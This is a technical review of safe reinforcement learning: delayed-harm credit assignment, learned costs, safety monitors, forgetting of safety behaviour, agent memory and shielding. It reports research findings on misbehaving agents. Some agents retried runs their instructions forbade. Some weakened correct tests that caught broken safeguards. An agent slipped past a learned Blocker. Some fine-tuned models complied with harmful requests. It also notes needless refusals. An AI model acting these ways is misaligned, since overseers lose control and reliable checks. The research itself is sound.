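When an agent recalls a past event, *temporal value transport* credits the actions the agent took at that time. If recalling the open valve at step 600 helps the tank agent, the method credits its action at step 10 directly, however many steps lie between. This works only if the agent already stores the event and recalls it when it matters. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also object that the rewards it adds may change which policy is best.

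Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, describes how it estimates the probability that the agent took each action, given what happened later. By Bayes' theorem,

P(action | situation, burst) / P(action | situation) = P(burst | situation, action) / P(burst | situation)

Suppose the agent leaves the valve ajar in 10% of all runs, but in 90% of the runs that end in a burst. The ratio is 9, so leaving it ajar makes a burst nine times as likely as usual. Wiping a gauge is as common in runs that end in a burst as in all runs, so its ratio is 1 and the method assigns it no blame. The method can also assign credit to actions the agent did not take, which is useful when trying them would be dangerous.

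But these probabilities depend on the agent's current behaviour. Suppose the agent improves and now leaves the valve ajar in only 1% of runs. The correct ratio becomes 45, but an estimator that still uses the old figure of 90% will give 90. In Schubert's experiments on small tasks, the method clearly beat ordinary time-based credit on every task when it had perfect hindsight probabilities, but the learned estimate lagged behind the changing policy.

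*Synthetic returns*, which Schubert calls state-associative learning, estimate how much each past state contributes to a later reward, regardless of the time between them. Unrelated events in between therefore don't get credit just because they happened closer to the reward.

Much of the newer work applies these ideas to language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. This work still uses return decomposition almost unchanged. One method, SPA-RL, trains a small network to estimate progress toward the goal and credits each step with the increase in estimated progress.

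*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies hindsight credit assignment to agents whose actions are free text. According to Zhang, a language model reads the finished run and generates alternative continuations for each turn. This avoids rerunning the environment, but the credit then depends on the model's guess about what would have happened. Zhang recommends checking such guesses by rerunning the environment from a restored state.

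Zhang's survey maps older methods to current ones but does not include value transport or synthetic returns. It treats how to assign credit for storing and retrieving memories as an open problem, since retrieving a note may look useless at turn 5 but prove critical at turn 25.

### Adding accumulated cost to the state

The methods described so far treat harm as negative reward. Some harms, such as a worker's radiation dose or the wear on a bearing, build up toward a limit. An agent that sees only the present dose rate can't tell whether the worker has reached 5% or 95% of the yearly limit.

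Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost c to the state s, so the agent sees the pair (s, c). Each state the agent visits adds its cost to c. If c exceeds the limit, the agent receives a penalty of λ times c, and then λ times each further cost. Here λ sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ above. Jiang and colleagues divide each penalty by γ^t, where t is the step at which it occurs. This cancels the discount, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

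When no run may exceed a cost limit, a policy that ignores past cost cannot in general be optimal. For example, an electric car should take different routes from the same junction depending on whether its battery is full or nearly empty.

They also show how large the penalty must be. To keep the probability of exceeding the limit below p, it is enough that

λ ≥ (R − R₀) / (p × limit)

where R is the best reward possible without any limit and R₀ is the best possible when no run may exceed it. With R = 100, R₀ = 80, a limit of 25 and p = 0.001, λ must be at least 800, so exceeding the limit costs at least 20,000. In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a high λ and reduce it by 5% whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the limit. For a rare harm this is risky, because a few quiet episodes say little about a danger of one in a thousand.

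The designer must also be able to measure harm at every step. In the tank example, an open valve does no measurable harm until the burst, so there is nothing to add up unless the designer already knows that leaving the valve open is dangerous.

### Learning blame from labels on whole runs

An inspector can often say whether a run was acceptable, but not what cost to assign each step or what the limit is. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns a cost for each step from these whole-run labels. It assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays that way.

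Their network estimates the probability that a run has not yet violated the rule by multiplying one factor per step. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a low factor marks a step that made a violation much more likely. A recurrent network updates a summary of the run at every step, and a second network compares the summaries before and after the step to produce that step's factor. Training adjusts the factors until their product matches the inspector's labels.

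The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so the product of the factors becomes a sum of costs. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the run has a 49% chance of being acceptable, and the steps cost 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02. A designer who wants at least 90% of runs to be acceptable limits the expected total cost to −log 0.9, or 0.105. Any standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then use these costs. The limit is conservative because the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

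Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks. The table covers the eight tasks in their main results. A policy passed if its average true cost was at most 25.

| Method | What it learns from | Tasks passed | Labelled runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | Acceptable or not | 8 | 2,749–5,830 |
| Simpler cost-and-threshold estimator | Acceptable or not | 3 | 6,000–12,000 |
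| RLSF | Feedback on runs, plus the limit | 7 | 3,244–15,227 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | The true cost of every step, plus the limit | 5 | None |

PPO-Lagrangian failed three tasks despite having full information, because Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate around the limit. TraCeS's safety came with some loss of reward. On a walking task, it earned 2,211 and RLSF earned 2,798, and both stayed within the limit. In a small study, a person labeled 100 runs of a simulated robot for each repetition of the training, and TraCeS avoided violations more often than the other two methods that learn from labels.

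None of these tasks tests a delayed hazard like the tank burst. Harm in them accumulates, and the learned cost usually peaked close to the step at which the total crossed the limit. That is the right place to mark when the violation happened. For the tank, however, the cost would peak near step 650, and the algorithm would still have to trace the burst back to step 10.

Low and colleagues allow an inspector to label partial runs, which helps to locate the violation. But a label of "acceptable so far" at step 300 also trains the network to assign little blame to step 10, since no violation has happened yet. With a single label at the end, the network can still learn to assign blame to the valve if open valves are much more common in rejected runs. A designer looking for distant causes may therefore do better with fewer labels per run.

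### One score for a whole run of a language-model agent

Developers often train language-model agents by Monte Carlo learning, using a single score for a whole run that may last 100 turns or more. One widely used method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, equal to the attempt's score minus the group's average. Zhang notes that a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

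*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which adds a finer comparison. It looks for identical situations across attempts and compares the actions taken from each. On one page of a simulated shop, for example, clicking the first item ranked above clicking the second, and both ranked above turning to the next page. *State2State* (2026) gives the formula for the combined credit as

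credit = credit for the whole run + ω × credit for the step

where ω sets the weight of the step. In tests on household tasks with a small language model, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, measured success rates of 73% for GRPO and 86% for GiGPO.

If the screen doesn't show that a tank's valve is open, GiGPO will treat that tank and a safe one as the same situation. Zhang proves that a text record may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an operator leaves a valve open only on days when a relief line is connected, and the log doesn't record the line. No tank bursts, so the log is consistent both with open valves being harmless and with their being deadly without the line. To find out which is true, someone has to restore the same state and try both actions.

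Liu and colleagues tested how well a critic that predicts future reward can rank actions far from the outcome. They stopped runs partway, sampled several possible next actions, and continued the run several times from each one. In the third of situations furthest from the end, the critic ranked the actions at close to chance. Zhang estimates that runs on these tasks last only 5 to 20 turns.

The proposed remedy, SCALE, resembles return decomposition. The critic also predicts the probability that the task will succeed, and each action receives credit for changes in that probability. SCALE reduces this credit when recent predictions have been unreliable. It raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. A version that predicted a rare harm would often have no examples of that harm to learn from. If one run in 1,000 ends in a burst, 88% of training batches of 128 runs contain no burst.

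Other methods also adjust how far to trust the credit for a single step. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces that trust when differences in outcome come mostly from later chance events. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the mixture according to how improbable the model's own response was. *My FAULT* (2026) tests whether the heaviest penalty falls on the step that most needed correcting. In each of 300 failed runs, a separate language model marks the earliest step whose correction would most likely have prevented the failure, and the researchers measure how far the most heavily penalized step is from it. The same check would suit delayed hazards, where the marked step would be the one that caused the harm.

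### Tests on harm instead of task success

The tests of GiGPO, SCALE and the two adjustment methods measured whether agents finished their tasks, and Zhang's list of benchmarks for such agents includes none for safety. Task success is a poor measure of safety. If the tank agent completes its job at step 300 and the run ends there, training will reward everything it did, including leaving the valve slightly open.

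*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level credit on harms, but it trained a monitor that watches an agent, not the agent itself. Before each action, the monitor lets the agent proceed, asks for clarification or stops it. A language model had marked three points in each harmful training run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. The monitor's score for each decision depends on where the decision falls relative to these points.

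| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any visible sign | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sign visible, rule not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Rule being broken, harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule broken, before the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training compares each decision only with other decisions made at the same point in the same run. It also gives half the total weight to steps that require intervention, so the many routine steps do not outweigh them.

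Gu and colleagues trained the same small model with four forms of credit assignment. In the table, a miss is a harmful run in which the monitor did not step in by its last chance to do so.

| Form of credit | Harmful runs missed | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run (GRPO) | 31.5% | 73.4% |
| A score per step, compared across the whole task | 34.8% | 74.3% |
| GiGPO | 38.3% | 79.7% |
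| Comparison at the same point, with the timed scores | 26.4% | 70.1% |

Assigning credit to individual steps was not enough to reduce missed harm, since two of the three methods that did this missed more harm than the method that gave the whole run a single score. The method with the fewest misses also interrupted the most safe runs, so part of its advantage comes from greater caution. The labels already marked the warning sign and the last chance to prevent the harm, so none of the methods had to learn to find a distant cause.

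Gu and colleagues mention one method, RUBAS, that trains the acting agent on safety, but it scores complete runs. This work does not test whether step-level credit can teach an acting agent to avoid a harm hundreds of steps away.

### Learning the hazard from text

The strongest argument against these methods is that an agent may not need them. As described in the first section, a language model can learn from accident reports what an open valve leads to, while the temporal-difference learner in the earlier example needs more than a thousand bursts. If a hazard is documented, an agent can therefore learn about it without having to link the action to the delayed harm through its own experience.

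Some results from Gu and colleagues support the argument. They also gave their monitoring task to general models that were prompted but not trained for it. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 18.0% of harmful runs and did not flag 82.5% of safe ones. Their best trained monitor, a much smaller model, missed 21.7% of harmful runs and did not flag 74.8% of safe ones. The general models have had other training besides reading text, so the comparison doesn't isolate what they learned from reading text.

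Written rules can also guide the training of an agent that is not a language model. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses rules that span many steps, such as "Don't drive car after you drink wine." One network is trained to represent rules and another to represent runs, so that a run's representation is close to those of the rules it breaks. Another component spreads the cost of a violation over the earlier steps that led to it. In grid and navigation tasks, agents trained this way had violation rates up to four times lower than agents trained on the true cost, which arrived only at the moment of violation. The method still needed example runs that broke the rules, so the text did not entirely replace experience.

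An agent that knows the hazard must still remember the cue while it works. Dong and colleagues' agent receives its history along with the rule, because no one can tell from the present moment alone whether the driver has been drinking.

The agent also has to act in time on what it knows. Gu and colleagues started with a small model that missed 33.3% of harmful runs when only prompted. They then trained it to imitate labelled examples, which taught it the types of violation but did not reduce the misses. It missed 35.4% of harmful runs, although it interrupted far fewer safe ones. The misses fell to 27.2% only when they added credit for the timing of each decision.

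If a hazard is already documented, the designer can use that knowledge to remove the delay from training. The simplest way is to penalize the agent at step 10, as soon as it leaves the valve ajar, and refund the penalty when it closes the valve. Without the refund, the agent would learn to avoid the valve even for routine jobs that end safely. A language model can mark the relevant steps in recorded runs, as one did for Gu and colleagues, but the designer needs to check its marks against what happens in the plant or a simulator.

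## Keeping rare disasters from being forgotten in training

Training can teach an agent to close the bypass valve and later erase the lesson. Once the agent closes the valve every time, no more tanks burst, so its new experience doesn't show why the valve matters. Its neural network keeps changing to fit that experience, and its uncorrected estimates for an open valve can drift until leaving the valve open looks worthwhile again. The next burst restores the lesson, and the cycle starts over. Researchers call the loss of old knowledge through new training *catastrophic forgetting*.

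*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes this cycle in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the total future reward of each action. All situations share the same weights in a network, so training on some can change the estimates for others. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each situation would avoid the problem, because an entry changes only when the agent visits that situation.

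### How the last example disappears

A DQN learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which training draws random samples. Suppose the buffer holds the last 1,000,000 steps. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used this size for one of its agents. The tank agent leaves the valve ajar at training step 299,360, which causes its last burst at step 300,000. Each new step replaces the oldest one, so step 1,299,360 overwrites the valve mistake and step 1,300,000 overwrites the burst. For the 640 steps in between, the buffer contains the burst but not the mistake that caused it.

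The example has little influence even before it disappears. If the agent makes one update per step, each on 32 sampled steps, it draws the burst about once in 31,250 updates, or 32 times before the burst leaves the buffer. A buffer that never discarded anything would only slow the decline. By step 100 million, the agent would draw the burst about once in 3 million updates. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because it affects only the updates that include the burst.

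### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called *intrinsic fear*, which keeps dangerous states in a separate buffer and never discards them. This is practical because catastrophes are rare. After each catastrophe, the agent adds the states from the last k steps to the danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode to a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*. A second network, the *fear model*, trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers and gives each state s a score F(s) between 0 and 1.

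The score then lowers the target toward which the DQN adjusts its estimate for an action:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in s′. The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

The designer has to choose the fear radius, just as they choose the horizon of a safety critic. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. The researchers then used a radius of 20.

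The radius must include states from which the agent can still recover. An agent that enters the edge of the danger zone and turns back receives the penalty, which reinforces what it learned without a catastrophe. If the zone contains only states from which it can't recover, a successful agent never enters it and so never receives the penalty. For the tank, the radius must exceed 50 steps, the same minimum as for a safety critic's horizon. The fear model would also need an input that reveals the danger, such as the valve's position.

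A radius that is too large penalises harmless behaviour. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the value they used in one toy problem, it could reach 0.4. A second theorem shows that the loss from errors in the fear model shrinks as training examples are added, but its proof multiplies the model's complexity by 3,200, so the guarantee is very loose for a neural network. Both theorems limit only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes.

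In the toy problem with λ = 40, the player earned more reward for standing higher on a hill but died on going over the edge. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but then began always walking toward the edge. With intrinsic fear and a radius of 5, every agent stopped dying within 14 episodes. The results on Atari games were less uniform. Intrinsic fear raised the score in both *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*, but deaths fell only in *Asteroids* and stayed about the same in *Seaquest*.

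### Catastrophes that persist after human intervention

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent catastrophes from the start of training. A person watched the agent play for about four and a half hours, blocked every catastrophic action and penalised the agent for attempting it. A classifier trained on these decisions, the *Blocker*, then took over. For comparison, other agents received the penalties but could still carry out the actions. In Pong, the penalty exceeded anything an agent could gain in a game, yet the rate of catastrophes among these agents levelled off above zero.

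To find the reason, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted the catastrophic action, moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. They varied whether the agent kept learning, and whether it chose actions at random according to its learned probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Attempts per 100 episodes, learning on | Attempts per 100 episodes, learning off |
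|---|---|---|
| Random, by learned probability | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable | 7.9 | 0 |

The agent that made the 7.9 attempts chose no actions at random, so its network must at times have rated the catastrophic action as the best one. In the regular agent, the probability of such an action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3 after the agent had mastered the game. This agent used A3C, which learns from its latest steps and has no replay buffer, so a bigger buffer would not have helped.

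Switching off learning before deployment is therefore a simple protection, but it stops the agent from adapting to changes in the plant. The alternative is to keep the Blocker permanently. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, an early version failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training labels, deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

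Rarity also means that training a Blocker takes a lot of human time. The Pong version needed 120 examples of catastrophes. At first the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. A trained agent attempts one about once every 100,000 observations, so the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, whereas a person watching the tank would have to recognise the danger at least 50 steps before the burst.

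### Replaying catastrophes

Lipton and colleagues tried a simpler idea, sampling catastrophic states from memory more often, and found no improvement over an ordinary DQN. This is unsurprising for a delayed hazard, because replaying step 650 keeps the estimate for the burst accurate but not the hundreds of estimates that connect the burst to the valve.

In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. They saved the starting state of every episode that ended in a negative reward and began some later episodes from those states, so the car faced the same situations again. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

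This null result does not show whether the method prevents rare crashes, because eliminating a crash that happened once in 1,000 episodes would have raised the average by only about 0.002. The method does preserve the whole path from cause to harm, so it suits the tank, provided the designer has a simulator in which bursts are harmless.

Other methods select what to replay without identifying which events are disasters. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that favours experiences the agent has rarely replayed or predicts poorly. A burst's priority would start high and fall as the agent replayed it and learned to predict it.

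### Recent tests of forgotten safety behaviour

The main experiments above date from 2017 and 2018 and used small networks, mostly in simple games. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a simulated robot arm, which had to perform a series of household tasks without tipping a coffee mug, and then repeat the series. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard safe-learning method, tipped the mug much more often just after a change of task, even when the arm returned to a task it had already learned. The rule about the mug had not changed.

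The researchers also tested Safe EWC, which subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward and discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. It avoided the surge in violations but completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, so it may have been safer partly because it did less. Tipping a mug causes immediate harm, so the experiment does not show whether Safe EWC would preserve what an agent had learned about delayed harms.

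Language models can lose safety behaviour too, even when the new training data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss as catastrophic forgetting. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Every order made both models comply with harmful requests more often. Llama-3-8B's average compliance rate rose from 6% to 34%.

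They then mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. One method trained the model to give the supplied answers, and another trained it to match its own original outputs on those examples. The table gives averages over three orders for the other model, Mistral-7B. The last column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
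|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With supplied safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Matching original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Replay clearly works in this case, probably because safety examples made up 9% of the data and each one contained both the warning and the right response, but it also greatly increased needless refusals. Scores on the new tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both the forgetting and the excessive caution.

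### Lessons stored between sessions

A language-model agent can record lessons from its failures outside its weights, which stay fixed and so lose nothing. The record may be a full transcript, a short reflection or a general rule. Rules are the most compact, but they can be wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a faulty rule shapes the agent's later runs, so the agent may derive the same rule from those runs even after someone deletes the original. In one household test with a weaker model, ExpeL, which stores general rules, succeeded in 7% of tasks, compared with 29% for an agent without memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's own method keeps the transcripts, writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons.

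Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, store each lesson as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights the agent can load when needed. They gave an agent three further encounters with each of 185 tasks it had previously failed, with up to two attempts per encounter. With adapters, it solved 18.9% of the tasks in all three encounters, compared with 9.7% when it simply retried. Adapters also worked better than a shared text file of lessons. But the system loads an adapter only after a first attempt has failed, which would be too late for the tank.

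A written warning may also fail to change what the agent does. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions said that training for 100 epochs did not work and that it should not try again. The agent tried at least six more times across several runs, reasoning that the circumstances had changed. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried puzzles they had failed, with or without a record of the failure. The record had no clear effect on completion, and 43 of 54 retries in a follow-up test ended in the same failure as before. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) found that 81% of an agent's 142 failures resembled at least one later failure, although the agent was adding lessons throughout. There is no comparison figure for an agent without lessons, so this doesn't show that the lessons were useless.

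All of these results concern failed tasks. Studies of harm have found that stored experience can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless tasks, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. For GPT-4o on one web benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 51%. With extra instructions of the same length instead of memories, the rate was 38%, so the longer prompt was not the main cause. The memories showed the agent how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but also lowered success on harmless tasks.

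*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Fable models and GPT-5.6, and found a related problem. Agents' notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests later led them to weaken correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. The errors arose both when agents wrote notes that were too general and when they applied them.

A lesson about the tank should therefore state when it applies. It could say that a bypass valve left slightly open can burst the tank 640 steps later, so the agent must confirm the valve is shut after each use. A note that only said to avoid the valve would stop routine work, and one that called the valve safe to use would be worse. The harness should supply the lesson whenever the agent opens the valve, because a search for similar past failures may find nothing while the tank still looks normal.

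## Ruling out unsafe actions by tracking every possible state

The methods described so far train the agent to avoid harm, and later training can undo what it has learned. A designer who has a model of the plant can instead compute in advance which actions are unsafe and use a component called a *shield* to remove them before the agent chooses. The shield does the same job as the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained on human decisions, but it is computed from the model, so it needs no examples of catastrophes.

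A shield that observes the full state needs only a list of safe actions for each state. When part of the state is hidden, the shield must track which states are still possible. This set, called the *belief support*, contains every state with a probability above zero in the exact belief state, but not the probabilities.

### Updating the set of possible states

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, update the set after each action and observation. If B is the current set, then after action a and observation o the new set is

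B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

The update first collects every state the action could lead to from any state in the old set. It then removes the states in which the sensor could not have given the reading it gave.

Suppose a plant has two valves, A and B, and a sensor that can read the position of only one valve at a time. Starting the pump bursts the tank if valve A is open. The valves move only on command, and valve A sometimes jams when the agent tries to shut it. The table lists the positions that remain possible, with valve A first.

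| Step | Action | Sensor reading | Positions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | open–open, open–shut, shut–open, shut–shut |
| 10 | Read A | A open | open–open, open–shut |
| 11 | Read B | B shut | open–shut |
| 12 | Shut A, with the sensor still on B | B shut | open–shut, shut–shut |
| 13 to 589 | Read B | B shut | open–shut, shut–shut |

At step 590 the agent tries to start the pump. This is safe if valve A shut at step 12, but the valve may have jammed, so the shield blocks the action. The agent can still read valve A's sensor. If it shows the valve shut, the set of possible states shrinks to shut–shut and the shield permits the pump. If it shows the valve open, the agent has to try shutting it again.

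Suppose the sensor had shown valve A shut at step 10. The set would have contained only shut–shut from step 11 onward, and the shield would permit the pump at step 590. The two runs have identical actions and readings from step 11, so an agent that kept only its last 500 steps could not tell them apart. The shield can, using only four yes-or-no flags, one for each combination of positions, and it would need no more than those four at step 5,900.

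### From possible states to permitted actions

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) describes how to compute which sets of possible states are safe. The designer lists the states to avoid and the goal states. A set is *winning* if some way of acting never reaches a state to avoid and reaches a goal with probability 1, whichever state in the set is the true one. The shield permits an action only if the resulting set is also winning, whatever the next observation. It therefore rules out irrecoverable states as well as the harm itself, and it does not discount distant harm.

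Any chance of harm, however small, breaks this rule, as it does in the backward search of Xiong and colleagues. The designer therefore has to specify which transitions can happen, but not how likely they are. This approach suits rare disasters, which a learning agent may never encounter in training.

The shield takes goals into account because one that only avoids harm can leave the agent with no permitted action. Including goals prevents this, but the shield still doesn't steer the agent toward them. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually reach a goal, but there is no limit on how long that takes. For some other aims, remembering only the set of possible states is not enough. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics (Full Version)* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) gives a problem about long-run average reward that an agent can solve with finite memory, but not by remembering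 only this set.

Many planning programs replace the full set with a random sample of possible states. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added shields to such a planner in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. In their example, a robot on a slippery floor could be in column 2 or 3 of a grid, with an obstacle in column 5. A move east sometimes carries the robot two cells, so the shield blocks it. They warn that a sample can miss an unsafe state. With 1,000 independent samples, a state with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of never appearing, and the shield would then permit actions that are unsafe in that state.

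### What shields did for learning agents

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid-world tasks with 37 to 5,976 states. In one, a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. In another, an agent unsure of its position had to get through a maze of traps. Computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds. The table shows the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the tasks, for a basic learning algorithm called REINFORCE. Each episode could contain at most one violation.

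| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theory, since the shields came from correct models. The last row is more surprising because an agent that lost its shield gradually learned to avoid most of the actions the shield had blocked. It still committed a few violations, so a designer should keep the shield wherever a single violation is unacceptable.

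The experiments also varied the learner's memory. Some learners saw only the current observation, while others also received the belief support. Adding the belief support didn't make unshielded agents safe, because it shows where they might be but not what an action will lead to. It did help shielded agents learn. In the maze, a shielded agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn the task without the belief support but learned quickly with it. Even so, a shielded agent that saw only the current observation did far better than an unshielded one that received the observation, the belief support and the list of permitted actions. Shields also helped an agent with an LSTM, one of the learned memories described earlier.

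Part of the shield's benefit came from giving the agent successes to learn from. An agent acting at random in the maze crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps.

The shield made little difference to reward in one task and reduced it in another when episodes were very short. When the agent had to evade a faster robot, the actions the shield blocked would rarely have led to a collision, so agents earned similar rewards with and without it. In the fuel task with very short episodes, the unshielded rover earned more by risking an empty tank, while the shielded one turned back to refuel and ran out of time.

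### What it costs to compute a shield

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ sets of possible states. For the 37-state maze this is 137 billion, and for the largest of the six tasks it is a number with 1,799 digits. Many of these sets never occur, because all the states in a set must fit the latest observation. Storing the current set takes little memory, at one flag per state, but working out beforehand which sets are winning is computationally demanding.

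*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) lists the problem of deciding whether an agent can stay safe with certainty as EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve it in time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, and every algorithm that solves it needs exponential time on some models.

They also prove that a safe agent may need an enormous number of memory states. In their construction, the agent enters one of several loops without learning which, and all positions look the same. The loop lengths are the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each loop has its own action that is fatal at that loop's last position, and a reset action is fatal everywhere except at a last position. The agent stays safe by counting its steps and choosing an action whose loop cannot be at its last position. When the count reaches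 the product of all the lengths, the agent has to reset, because every loop would be at its last position.

With ten loops, which have only 129 positions in total, this happens at step 6,469,693,230, and a safe strategy needs at least that many memory states. A counter of that size is easy to store because it takes only 33 bits. The agent has a 50% chance of leaving the loop at each step, so such a long run would practically never happen, and the agent must prepare for it only because it has to avoid unsafe actions with certainty.

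A designer can reduce the computation by looking for a strategy with a small, fixed memory. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) proves that deciding whether a strategy with no memory can reach a goal with probability 1 is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed strategy by tracing which states it could reach and whether each still has a path to the goal. Finding such a strategy can take very long, because the number of candidates grows exponentially and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For a memory with m possible values, the designer makes m copies of the model and searches the larger model in the same way. SAT solvers, which are programs for solving logic puzzles of this type, often handle large cases well.

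Junges and colleagues give an example in which an agent needs memory. Three corridors run south from a passage and look identical inside. The middle one leads to the goal and the outer two lead to traps. An agent that starts in an outer corridor must go north to escape, but once it finds the middle corridor it must go south. Without memory, it has to treat all three corridors alike. One bit of memory that records whether it has reached the passage solves the problem.

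When a search finds no safe strategy, one that uses more memory might still exist. Junges and colleagues therefore build up the winning sets in stages, using each strategy they find as a shortcut in the next search. Their method handles models with billions of belief supports. It can miss some winning sets, in which case the shield is stricter than necessary but still safe.

### Building a shield from parts

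*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if all the shields permit it. Every state must belong to at least one part, and each part must include the states just beyond its border.

| Task and grid width | States in the full model | Time for a single shield | Time for a shield built from parts |
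|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Maze, 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze, 20 | 401 | Over 100,000 s | 1,605 s |
| Interception, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Interception, 16 | 49,235 | Over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

The paper claims that the method can handle environments 100 times larger than before, but the model sizes it lists support an increase of about five times. Agents with these shields committed no violations, but during learning they reached their goals in 75% of episodes, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. The researchers divided each model by hand.

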